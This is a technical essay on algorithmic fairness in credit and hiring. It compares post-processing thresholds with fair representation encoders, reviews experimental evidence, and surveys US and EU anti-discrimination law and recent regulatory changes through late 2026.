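Two methods with the same optimum may not both reach it. The largest experiment on which methods achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness points to post-processing, although the overview *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the common view that methods which act during training typically do best.

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing with group thresholds in two ways. Researchers compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could win merely because its model was better. They also usually required exact equality from post-processing while allowing other methods some disparity. Cruz and Hardt address the second problem with a procedure that finds the best thresholds for any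 permitted level of disparity. For the first, they introduce "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and resets its group thresholds for accuracy alone to show how good the underlying scores are.

"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" reports results from about 11,000 models trained on US census and medical survey data, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings of each. On each dataset, the researchers picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, which means setting group thresholds to maximize accuracy without a fairness constraint. They then varied that model's group thresholds. At every level of disparity, its accuracy matched or beat that of all the other models, within the margin of error.

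The representation method in the experiment, from Zemel and colleagues, did poorly. It could reduce disparity, but only with a large loss of accuracy, and none of its models came near the best trade-offs. Some other fairness methods were more useful than you would expect from their rank. On three of the five census tasks, the model that Cruz and Hardt picked came from a fairness method, which had evidently produced better scores. Applying new thresholds to those scores still gave the best trade-off.

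The experiment is limited as evidence about parity because it measured equalized odds, used only tabular data, and included just two methods that transform the data before training, neither of them an adversarially trained encoder. The conclusion probably also holds for parity on similar data, because Agarwal and Deshpande proved that group thresholds are optimal for parity whenever the scores are close to the true probabilities.

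*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied a standard threshold tool to models in eight settings, including lending, criminal justice and healthcare. The tool reduced the disparity in nine of the 14 cases with an initial parity gap above 0.2, but increased it in three of the four cases with a gap below 0.05. All five failures among the large gaps became improvements when Narla either ignored very small groups or set the thresholds on data not used to train the model. A bank should therefore set thresholds on separate data, and it has little reason to adjust a model that is already near parity. The counts are small, and two of the eight settings used the same law school data.

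*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compared interventions before, during and after training on synthetic data with a formal privacy guarantee. Post-processing gave the most stable balance of fairness and accuracy across four datasets. Methods applied during training kept accuracy high but reduced disparity less. Reweighing, which changes how much each training record counts, reliably improved parity but often reduced accuracy.

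All three experiments gave each model one known task, the setting in which theory predicts no advantage for representations.

### When the tasks are unknown

Madras and colleagues tested the harder setting with Heritage Health, a dataset of insurance claims and medical records for more than 60,000 patients. The sensitive attribute was whether a patient was over 70. The original task was to predict the Charlson index, which indicates the risk of death in the next few years. For the transfer tasks, they held out the ten most common groups of medical conditions and predicted whether a patient had filed a claim for each.

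They trained an encoder against an adversary that took Z itself as input, and rewarded the encoder for keeping enough information to reconstruct the original record. Without that reward, nothing in training would have encouraged the encoder to keep information irrelevant to the original task. They then froze the encoder and trained an ordinary classifier on Z for each of the ten conditions, with no fairness term.

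For comparison, they trained three networks on the original task and reused their internal layers in the same way. One had no fairness constraint, one had an output penalty, and one had an adversary that received only the network's prediction and the true label. In theory the last two are nearly the same, because the best adversary with only those inputs measures the disparity that a penalty would add to the loss. They also trained classifiers for each new task directly on the original data.

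The results below are averages of the figures that Madras and colleagues list for each of the ten tasks. The equalized odds gap is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates, so it can range from 0 to 2. The last column gives the accuracy of a probe trained to predict the patient's age group.

| Classifier trained on | Average equalized odds gap | Probe accuracy |
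|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.26 | not reported |
| Layer of unconstrained network | 0.24 | 0.787 |
| Layer of network with output penalty | 0.23 | 0.784 |
| Layer of network with output-only adversary | 0.25 | 0.786–0.787 |
| Z, from the encoder with an adversary on Z | 0.16 | 0.761 |

Constraining the output on the original task barely reduced the gaps on the new tasks. The encoder trained with a constraint on its representation gave the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks, with only slightly lower accuracy than the other methods. Madras and colleagues report that it improved on classifiers trained on the original data by about 20 per cent on average, but the gaps they list for the ten tasks imply about 40 per cent.

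This supports the case for representations, but it does not demonstrate demographic parity, because the adversary's objective and the measure of success were both equalized odds. Madras and colleagues say their other objectives gave similar results but do not report the figures.

The encoder also did not remove age from Z. Always guessing the larger age group would be right about 74 per cent of the time, and the probe reached 76.1 per cent. That difference implies a total variation distance of at least 0.08 between the groups, however the probe's errors are divided between them. Some classifier on Z could therefore accept one age group at a rate 8 percentage points higher than the other. For the other networks, the lower bound on the distance is about 0.17 or 0.18. An encoder trained for equalized odds does not have to hide age completely, since it may keep differences that result from different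 rates of illness.

Pouget and colleagues later ran a transfer test that did measure demographic parity, with less encouraging results. On each of two datasets, census data and Heritage Health, they trained five representation methods with the labels of a single task and tested each representation on four other tasks. The methods did reasonably well when the new task was closely related to the original one, but much worse when it was only loosely related. For some Heritage Health tasks, classifiers trained on supposedly fair representations had larger parity gaps than classifiers trained on the original data with no fairness measures.

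That does not contradict the guarantee, which limits the gap only by the total variation distance. On one of those tasks, the classifier trained on the original data had a gap of 0.20, and a representation with a distance of 0.4 would allow a gap twice as large. One likely cause of the larger gap is that the encoder had discarded the features most useful for the new task, so the classifier relied on the remaining ones, including traces of age.

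Pouget and colleagues also tried replacing the task labels with a reward for preserving the original data. For the *FARE* method, this clearly improved results on loosely related tasks and worsened them on closely related ones. A producer with a specific task in mind should therefore train for it, while one who expects many different tasks should give more weight to general information. In either case, a small parity gap on the training task is poor evidence about the gaps other consumers can produce.

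### Which intervention to use

| Situation | Intervention |
|---|---|
| One known task, and the decision-maker knows A for each applicant and may use it | Group thresholds on the most accurate model available, set on fresh data |
| One known task, and A is available only for the training data | A parity penalty, followed by a check of the acceptance rates |
| One known task, but an untrusted party will act on the output | Release of a decision that satisfies parity, without the underlying score |
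| Several or unknown tasks, and consumers see only Z | An independent representation that keeps general information, with a test of how well Z predicts A |
| Consumers can also obtain A or the original data | A parity requirement on each consumer's decisions, because Z no longer binds them |

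## How anti-discrimination law treats the different points of intervention

Group thresholds give the most accurate parity rule for a single task, but a US lender that uses them risks breaking the law. US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that ignores the characteristic but disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. A company can lower its risk of an impact claim by measuring outcomes by group and making them more equal, but the steps it takes may support a treatment claim.

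### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has held their current job for less than two years. Applying the rule only to women, or adopting it to keep women out, would be disparate treatment. A disparate treatment claim requires intent but not hostility, so a man can bring one if the bank refused him in order to favour women.

If a bank applies a rule to everyone and more women than men fail it, a woman may have a disparate impact claim. She has to show that this particular rule causes the disparity. The bank can answer that the rule meets a legitimate business need. She can still win if another rule would meet that need equally well with less disparity.

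The Supreme Court first accepted disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 2015 it accepted them under the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) points out that the Court examines each statute separately and has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them.

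Demographic parity bears only on the first step of a disparate-impact claim. A bank with a large parity gap can win if the court accepts its business justification, and equal final rates are not always a defence. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 per cent of Black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion to supervisor. The state then promoted 23 per cent of the Black candidates and 13.5 per cent of the white ones. The Supreme Court still let Black candidates who had failed the test challenge it, because Title VII protects individuals, not just the group as a whole.

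*Teal* matters for the choice of intervention because an employer that corrects only its final acceptance rates may leave a disparity at an earlier stage. An independent representation avoids this at every stage that uses only Z.

### The four-fifths ratio

The best-known numerical test of impact comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The earlier ratio of 0.75, from 60 men and 45 women, would fail this test, but selecting 48 women would raise the ratio to 0.8, which is enough to pass.

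A fixed ratio and a fixed parity gap are different tests:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Parity gap | Ratio | Four-fifths test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.83 | Passes |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.75 | Fails |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 | Passes |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | Fails |

The last employer selects one group at half the rate of the other, although the gap between the rates is only five percentage points. The first employer passes even though its gap is 15 points.

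If the higher of two groups' acceptance rates is p, the four-fifths test allows a gap of at most 0.2p. A producer who guarantees a gap of at most ε can therefore promise a passing ratio only to consumers whose higher rate is at least 5ε. With ε = 0.05, those consumers must accept at least a quarter of one group. An employer whose higher rate is 10 per cent would need ε = 0.02, and one with a rate of 1 per cent would need ε = 0.002. A producer who does not know the consumers' acceptance rates cannot promise them any particular ratio.

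The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 95 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women passes easily, though it refuses women twice as often as men.

The guidelines treat four-fifths as a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on very few people. If 20 men and 20 women apply and two men and one woman get jobs, the rates are 0.10 and 0.05, which fails the four-fifths test, but hiring one more woman would have made them equal. The guidelines apply to employment, not lending. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies" for assessing disparities.

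### When each procedure uses the sensitive attribute

For a treatment claim, it matters whether a procedure uses A while someone builds it, when it processes an applicant, or both.

| Procedure | A used to build it | A used for each applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting A from the data | No | No |
| Group thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Parity penalty on a model that does not receive A | Yes | No |
| Encoder that takes only X | Yes | No |
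| Encoder that takes X and A | Yes | Yes, by the producer |

Group-specific thresholds are the most exposed to legal challenge. A man whom the bank refuses at a score of 0.4 can point to a woman whom it approved at the same score, and under the bank's own rule the reason is sex. In employment, Title VII has since 1991 expressly forbidden employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests because of race or sex. In lending, the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allows statistical credit scoring systems to use age as a variable under certain conditions, but no other protected characteristic.

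That commentary also creates a problem for encoders that take A as an input. If a credit bureau computes Z from an applicant's record and her sex, and the bank computes a score from Z, sex is a variable in the combined system even though the bank never sees it. Dividing the work between two companies does not obviously change that. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Deborah Hellman, 2020) partly defends such designs. Hellman argues that the law may permit some uses of a protected trait inside an algorithm, such as determining which other information is predictive for a particular group.

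An encoder trained with A but run without it is easier to defend, because it uses the same function for everyone and its producer settles that function before anyone applies. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of firefighter promotion exams because white candidates had done better than Black and Hispanic candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for disparate impact if it had used the results. But the majority accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

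Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) makes a broader version of this argument. Building a model involves many choices, and a designer can take race into account in some of them without discriminating against anyone. Kim would therefore require the heavy justification that courts demand for affirmative action only if a particular step discriminates.

The counter-argument is that changing people's features because of their group is itself disparate treatment, even during training. *Ricci* permits an employer to design a test to provide fair opportunity, but an encoder's training objective directly rewards equal distributions. In a separate opinion in *Ricci*, which the FTC quotes with approval, Justice Scalia objected to employers making decisions "based on (because of)" racial outcomes. The CFPB is also concerned that disparate-impact liability may lead lenders to consider protected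 characteristics "in developing policies and procedures", which it considers contrary to the purposes of the lending statute. Training an encoder with A arguably involves considering them in this way.

The CFPB's new commentary adds a narrower test. A neutral criterion remains unlawful if it functions as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. A Z that is independent of the protected characteristic cannot be such a proxy, but the encoder may use proxies internally. An encoder that sees only X could infer sex from a person's work history and purchases, much as the penalised image classifiers inferred gender. It could then give a woman who scores 0.4 the same code as a man who scores 0.7. A man refused under this encoding could argue that the encoder used his work history and purchases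 as a proxy for his sex.

Another encoder might achieve independence by discarding detail, such as dropping the postcode and merging income bands. This is closer to an employer abandoning an unnecessary height requirement. Both encoders can produce an independent Z, so testing Z alone cannot distinguish them. A producer worried about treatment claims also has to examine how the encoder assigns codes to men and women who are otherwise alike.

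Courts have not decided whether training an encoder with A is disparate treatment, or whether an encoder may lawfully take A as an input if the decision-maker sees only Z. The ranking of the procedures by risk is therefore an inference from cases about exams and regulations about scores.

Lenders may also have trouble obtaining A. Regulation B restricts what they can ask applicants, and they cannot use information allowed only for a self-test when they evaluate creditworthiness. It is unclear whether training an encoder on such information counts as using it this way. Without recorded race, lenders and regulators often estimate it from surnames and addresses, a method the FTC calls "dodgy". Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still use such estimates to check their own compliance. The agency declined, partly because the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

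### The position in the United States in late 2026

Federal agencies have reduced the legal pressure to equalise outcomes while continuing to enforce the ban on disparate treatment. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directs all agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The order also instructs the attorney general to repeal or amend the impact regulations under Title VI, which covers racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the attorney general must consider whether federal authority overrides state laws.

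On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test", which had been in Regulation B since 1977, and added a sentence stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for one. The CFPB reasoned that the Act lacks wording about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect", of the kind the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed disparate-impact claims under other statutes. Opponents replied that a 1976 Senate report had expressly told courts and agencies that they could consider the effects of a lender's practices.

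Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact claims under the Act, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed without deciding that such claims exist. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, Greenberg Traurig gives 21 July 2026 as the rule's effective date and says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

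The same rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit programme. This exemption previously let lenders reserve some credit for disadvantaged groups, so the change closes one possible legal route to using A at decision time. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. They are challenging the removal of the effects test, the limits on special programmes and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

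The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed on 7 August 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. It will no longer bring disparate impact claims in any context but will still bring disparate treatment claims against lenders. The FTC argues that the only reliable way to avoid disparate impact liability is to balance outcomes by race and other characteristics, and that almost any policy affects groups differently. It cites the legal scholar Gail Heriot, who promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could find a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group. She had not had to pay when she wrote about the offer in 2020.

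In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) until 2025, rejects the claim that disparate-impact law forces employers to favour some groups. Burrows argues that the law protects people of every race and sex and forbids only unjustified impact, so an employer can keep a job-related requirement if there is no less discriminatory alternative. This is a strong answer to the claim that the law demands equal outcomes, but a weaker one to the practical point that a cautious employer may prefer equal outcomes to the expense of proving its justification in court.

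On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's impact guidelines for employment are unconstitutional. Under this opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable or useful, or that it helps serve a valid business purpose. The person suing must identify an equally effective alternative that produces less disparity. A parity-constrained model would often not qualify. In the loan example, the best parity rule reduced accuracy from 75 to 73 per cent, so a company could argue that the rule was not equally effective.

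The EEOC is also preparing to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by 20 October 2026 the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and that the withdrawal would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines.

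None of these actions amends a statute. Title VII still provides for disparate-impact claims, and the Supreme Court's decision still allows them under the Fair Housing Act, which matters to mortgage lenders. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* stresses that the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims survive.

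Some states and cities have rules specifically for automated hiring. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish the ratios of selection rates between groups, but it sets no minimum ratio.

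A company that operates nationally therefore still has reason to measure disparities, but the federal government is now more likely to question how the company reduces them. Using an encoder that never receives A for an applicant is less risky than setting group thresholds, provided the encoder does not achieve the same result by inferring A.

### The European Union

EU equality law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Using the protected attribute A openly at decision time is legally risky in the EU too. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers set different premiums for men and women.

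The EU's AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties for lending and hiring systems until 2 December 2027.

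A provider often needs the protected attribute A to look for bias, but EU data protection law generally prohibits processing sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion or health. The AI Act makes an exception when such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The 2026 amendment extended this exception to companies that deploy high-risk systems and to other AI systems. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data under data protection law, so a bank needs only an ordinary legal basis to use them to look for bias.

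These conditions suit an encoder that takes only X, because its producer can delete A after training and testing. An encoder that takes A as an input needs A for every new applicant, which is harder to reconcile with a temporary exception for correcting bias.

Neither US nor EU law requires the representation Z to be independent of the protected attribute A. A US disparate impact claim depends on the results of a particular practice and the reasons for it, and the four-fifths ratio applies to selection rates. The AI Act requires providers to look for bias and act on it, but it sets no maximum parity gap and leaves the choice of method to them. In either system, a producer can offer evidence that Z is independent of A as part of a defence, but a consumer of Z is still responsible for its own decisions.

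## Training an encoder to hide group membership

A producer who knew every applicant's chance of repayment could make the representation independent of sex by ranking men and women separately, as in the example with seven codes. In practice, producers have only a sample of records with many features, so they train an encoder on that sample. Training rewards the encoder for keeping useful information and penalises it for dependence between Z and A. The methods differ mainly in how they measure that dependence, and therefore in what a penalty of zero would prove.

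### The common objective

Most methods use some version of an objective that Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, proposed:

loss = α × (error in reconstructing X from Z) + γ × (error in predicting Y from Z) + β × (dependence between Z and A).

Y is the true label, such as repayment, and the producer chooses the weights α, β and γ. The producer trains the encoder with a decoder, which reconstructs X, and a predictor, which estimates Y, then keeps only the encoder. Without the first two terms, the encoder could minimize the loss by giving everyone the same code.

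The producer first has to decide what Z is for. If there is one known task, the reconstruction weight α can be zero, because nobody needs the rest of the record. If the tasks are unknown, the reconstruction term matters most, and Madras and colleagues found that their transfer experiment worked better with no prediction term. But Louizos, Swersky and colleagues warn in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015) that an encoder trained without labels may produce codes nearly useless for predicting Y if A and Y are correlated. A producer with labels for only some people can still train on everyone, since only the prediction term needs labels.

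When base rates differ, Y carries information about A, so the prediction term and the penalty conflict. Gupta et al. reduce the conflict by giving A to the predictor during training. The predictor then gets the base rates from A, so encoding them in Z doesn't improve its predictions. But this can produce a Z that is useless without A. Suppose half of each group repays, and Z is 1 for men who repay and women who default, and 0 for everyone else. Z and A together determine repayment, so the training predictor is perfect, but a bank that sees only Z learns nothing about repayment. Similarly, Louizos et al. and Madras et al. give A to the decoder so that it can reconstruct a man's record as a man's without needing Z to store his sex.

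The producer also has to decide whether to give the encoder A as an input. An encoder with A can shift the two groups' codes by different amounts until they overlap. Without A, it has to discard the features that differ between groups or infer A from them. Giving the encoder A therefore makes group membership easier to hide, but it creates the legal exposure described above and requires A for every new applicant.

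No formula converts β into a parity gap, so producers usually train several encoders with different weights and measure the results. Madras and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 4, with seven random seeds for each. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026), in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, instead adjust the weight λ during training. After each pass through the data, they compute the ratio r of the groups' acceptance rates and compare it with a target τ:

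new λ = λ + η × (τ − r)/τ, kept between 0.1 and 1.

The penalty grows while the ratio r is below the target and shrinks once r is above it. The constant η sets the size of each adjustment. The adversary receives only the classifier's output, so the constraint applies to outputs, despite the paper's title. To apply the same rule to an encoder, a producer would have to replace r with a measure of dependence between Z and A.

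### Matching the use of prototypes

Zemel and colleagues measured dependence by how often each group uses each prototype. Their encoder gives a person with record x a probability for each prototype v, proportional to exp(−distance(x, v)), so nearby prototypes are more likely. The penalty is

Σ |average probability among men − average probability among women|, summed over the prototypes.

Training moves the prototypes and changes how much each feature counts towards the distance.

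If consumers receive one prototype drawn at random for each person, the largest parity gap that any of them can produce on the training data is half of this penalty. A penalty of zero would then mean that the prototype is exactly independent of group membership on that data. Neither result holds if consumers receive the probabilities themselves.

The drawn prototype is a single category, which limits how much information Z can hold. To make the representation more flexible, Edwards and Storkey replaced the prototypes with a neural network and the comparison of averages with an adversary.

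### Training against an adversary

The adversary is a second network, h, that receives Z and estimates the probability that A = 1. Edwards and Storkey measure its success by

D = average of [A log h(Z) + (1 − A) log(1 − h(Z))],

which is the negative of the usual log-loss, also called cross-entropy. The adversary tries to raise D and the encoder tries to lower it. Training alternates between them on small batches of data:

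1. Encode a batch and compute the reconstruction error, the prediction error and D.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, and adjust the encoder, decoder and predictor to reduce the total loss.
3. Hold those three fixed, and adjust the adversary to raise D.
4. Repeat with a new batch.

The encoder and the adversary have to stay roughly matched. According to Edwards and Storkey, the encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor. They found that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary when its accuracy rose above 90 per cent and to pause the encoder when that accuracy fell below 60 per cent. They offer no guarantee that the procedure converges.

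Zhou and colleagues point out that making the adversary as wrong as possible can leave information about A in the representation. If the adversary is wrong about everyone, a consumer can recover A exactly by reversing its guesses. The adversary's next update will also reverse them, so training can swing back and forth instead of settling.

Like ordinary accuracy, log-loss gives too little weight to small groups. Madras and colleagues illustrate this with a one-digit Z and a population in which 5 per cent of people have A = 1:

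| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Z = 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The adversary with the lowest log-loss estimates the probability that A = 1 as 3 per cent when Z = 0 and 40 per cent when Z = 1. Both are below one half, so its best guess is A = 0 for every member of both groups. But Z is 1 for 40 per cent of the small group (A = 1) and only 3 per cent of the large one. A bank that approved everyone with Z = 1 and no one else would have a parity gap of 0.37.

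Their alternative averages the adversary's errors within each group before combining them:

L = 1 − (average of |h(Z) − A| where A = 0) − (average of |h(Z) − A| where A = 1).

When the adversary guesses only 0 or 1, L equals 2 × (balanced accuracy) − 1, and its maximum equals the largest possible parity gap. In the example, the best adversary guesses A = 1 whenever Z = 1 and reaches L = 0.37.

The example slightly overstates the weakness of log-loss, because the adversary's estimates of 3 and 40 per cent differ and the encoder would still receive some penalty. Knowing Z lowers the best log-loss by about 0.03 nats here. If the groups were equal in size and the distribution of Z within each group were unchanged, the reduction would be about 0.11 nats. The encoder is therefore penalised much less for the same parity gap when one group is small.

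Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the group-normalised loss can be hard to optimise with gradients. On census data, it gave the highest accuracy when they required a small parity gap. Its advantage was inconsistent elsewhere, which they attribute to unstable training.

If even the best possible adversary could do no better than chance, Z would be independent of A. A score of zero in training means only that one particular network failed. The adversary that Madras and colleagues used on census data had a single hidden layer of eight units. Gupta and colleagues explain that an adversary's success gives a lower bound on the information about A in Z, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. Because every real adversary is limited, the true amount can be far above the lower bound. A producer therefore has to test the finished encoder with newly trained probes.

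### Comparing the groups' distributions directly

Louizos and colleagues avoid the adversary by computing a distance between the groups' codes, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how close two codes are, such as

k(z, z′) = exp(−c‖z − z′‖²),

which is 1 for identical codes and near 0 for distant ones. The constant c determines how quickly it falls. The penalty is

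(average k between two men) + (average k between two women) − 2 × (average k between a man and a woman).

If men and women have the same distribution of codes, a man's code is on average as close to women's codes as to other men's, and the penalty is zero. With a kernel like this one, and in the limit of unlimited data, the penalty is zero only if the distributions are identical. With more than two groups, Louizos and colleagues compare each group with the whole population.

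A small positive penalty guarantees much less than a penalty of zero. Suppose every man has the code 0, while half the women have −0.1 and half have 0.1. With c = 1, the penalty is about 0.0003, but the codes reveal everyone's sex. A consumer that accepts only people with the code 0 has a parity gap of 1.

An encoder can lower this penalty by shrinking all its codes towards one point, without hiding anything, so training also has to fix the scale of Z. The encoder of Louizos and colleagues produces a normal distribution for each person and draws Z from it. A second term penalises each person's distribution for differing from a standard normal. If that term reached zero for everyone, Z would be pure noise. In practice it only keeps the codes within a common range, and the MMD penalty removes more of the remaining dependence on group membership.

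The transfer experiment of Madras and colleagues also shows that MMD can be misleading. The internal layer of their unconstrained network had an MMD of 0.011, and the internal layer of one network with an output-only adversary had an MMD of 0.000034, about 300 times lower. Yet the probe predicted age group equally well from both layers.

Zhou and colleagues use distance covariance, another measure that is zero only under independence. They also use it to reward dependence between Z and Y, so one number α between 0 and 1 controls the balance:

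loss = −α × dependence(Z, Y) + (1 − α) × dependence(Z, A) + λ × (distance of Z from a standard normal distribution).

If Y is independent of A, a representation can provably achieve both aims for any α. Otherwise, α determines how much of the information shared by Y and A stays in Z.

### Bounding mutual information from above

Mutual information does convert into a limit on the parity gap, but a producer needs to be sure not to underestimate it. Gupta and colleagues start from the identity

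I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | A),

where X includes A if the encoder receives it. The first term on the right is everything Z reveals about a person's record. The second is what Z reveals about the record to someone who already knows the person's group. The difference is what Z reveals about the group.

To avoid underestimating the difference, they use an upper bound on the first term and a lower bound on the second. The upper bound is the average divergence of each person's code distribution from a standard normal distribution. The lower bound comes from a matching task in which a model is given a person's record and has to pick out that person's code from the codes of M people in the same group. The more accurate the model is, the more Z reveals about individuals within a group. Training therefore penalizes the encoder for all the information in Z, but reduces the penalty for information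 that distinguishes people of the same sex.

If this upper bound were zero over the whole population, Z would be independent of A. However, the matching game's estimate cannot exceed log M, so a very detailed Z may look more dependent on A than it is.

In practice, Gupta and colleagues double the subtracted term because the results are better, but the quantity they minimise is then no longer an upper bound on the information Z carries about A. Suppose the two terms are 3 and 2.9 nats, so Z carries 0.1 nats about A. Doubling the second term gives 3 − 5.8 = −2.8 nats, which is below the true value. A producer who trains this way and wants the guarantee has to compute the original bound afterwards.

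### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a neural network that can run backwards, so each output corresponds to exactly one input. Given the probability density of the inputs, one can calculate the density of the outputs exactly. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2022) use one flow to encode men and another to encode women, and train them to make the two output densities match. Training penalizes the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each density to the other.

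In the simplest case, X is income, normally distributed with an average of $50,000 for men and $40,000 for women, and a standard deviation of $10,000 for both. Each encoder subtracts its own group's average and divides by $10,000. Both groups' codes then have a standard normal distribution, and a man who earns $55,000 gets the same code, 0.5, as a woman who earns $45,000.

A penalty of zero proves independence if the input densities are correct, but the producer has to estimate them from data. If each estimate is within a total variation distance of ε/2 of the truth, the largest parity gap is at most the distance calculated from the estimates plus ε. This bound is stronger evidence than an adversary's failure to predict A, but densities are hard to estimate well for records with many features. The producer also needs to know A for every new person to choose the right encoder.

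### Linear erasure from existing embeddings

Many producers start from a pretrained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes for texts or images, and lack the resources to retrain the model. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) edits the embeddings after the model has computed them. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that this edit makes the groups' average embeddings equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. The edit is calculated from only averages and covariances, so it needs no training loop.

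Let x be an embedding, μ the overall average, Σ the covariance matrix, and δ the men's average minus the women's. For two groups, and an invertible Σ, the general formula reduces to

Z = x − s(x)δ, where s(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The score s(x) is a linear prediction of a person's sex, scaled so that men average exactly 1 more than women. Subtracting s(x)δ therefore brings the two groups' averages together.

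The covariance matrix lets LEACE preserve more of the original embedding. Suppose each applicant has two credit scores, and the first equals the second plus 1 for men and minus 1 for women. Removing the direction in which men's and women's averages differ would replace the first score with a constant, while LEACE replaces it with a copy of the second. Both results contain the same information, so a consumer who trains a new predictor has no reason to prefer either. The difference matters when an existing model, trained on the original embeddings, is used on the edited ones.

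For any linear score with weights w and constant b, equal averages imply

If an encoder is trained so that its representation Z has the same mean in both groups, A = 0 and A = 1, then any linear model with weights w and intercept b gives the two groups the same average score: E[w·Z + b | A = 0] = w·E[Z | A = 0] + b = w·E[Z | A = 1] + b = E[w·Z + b | A = 1].

The average score is therefore the same for men and women, whatever the weights. This also means that, under a convex loss such as log-loss or squared error, a linear model cannot use Z to predict A better than a constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, each group's average loss is at least the loss at that group's average score. The two groups have the same average score, so always predicting that score does at least as well. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that if no linear model beats a constant guess under any such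 loss, the groups' averages must be equal.

Equal group means are a much weaker condition than independence. In the earlier example, with every man at 0 and the women at −0.1 and 0.1, both groups average 0, so LEACE would change nothing, but a predictor that squares Z still identifies everyone's sex.

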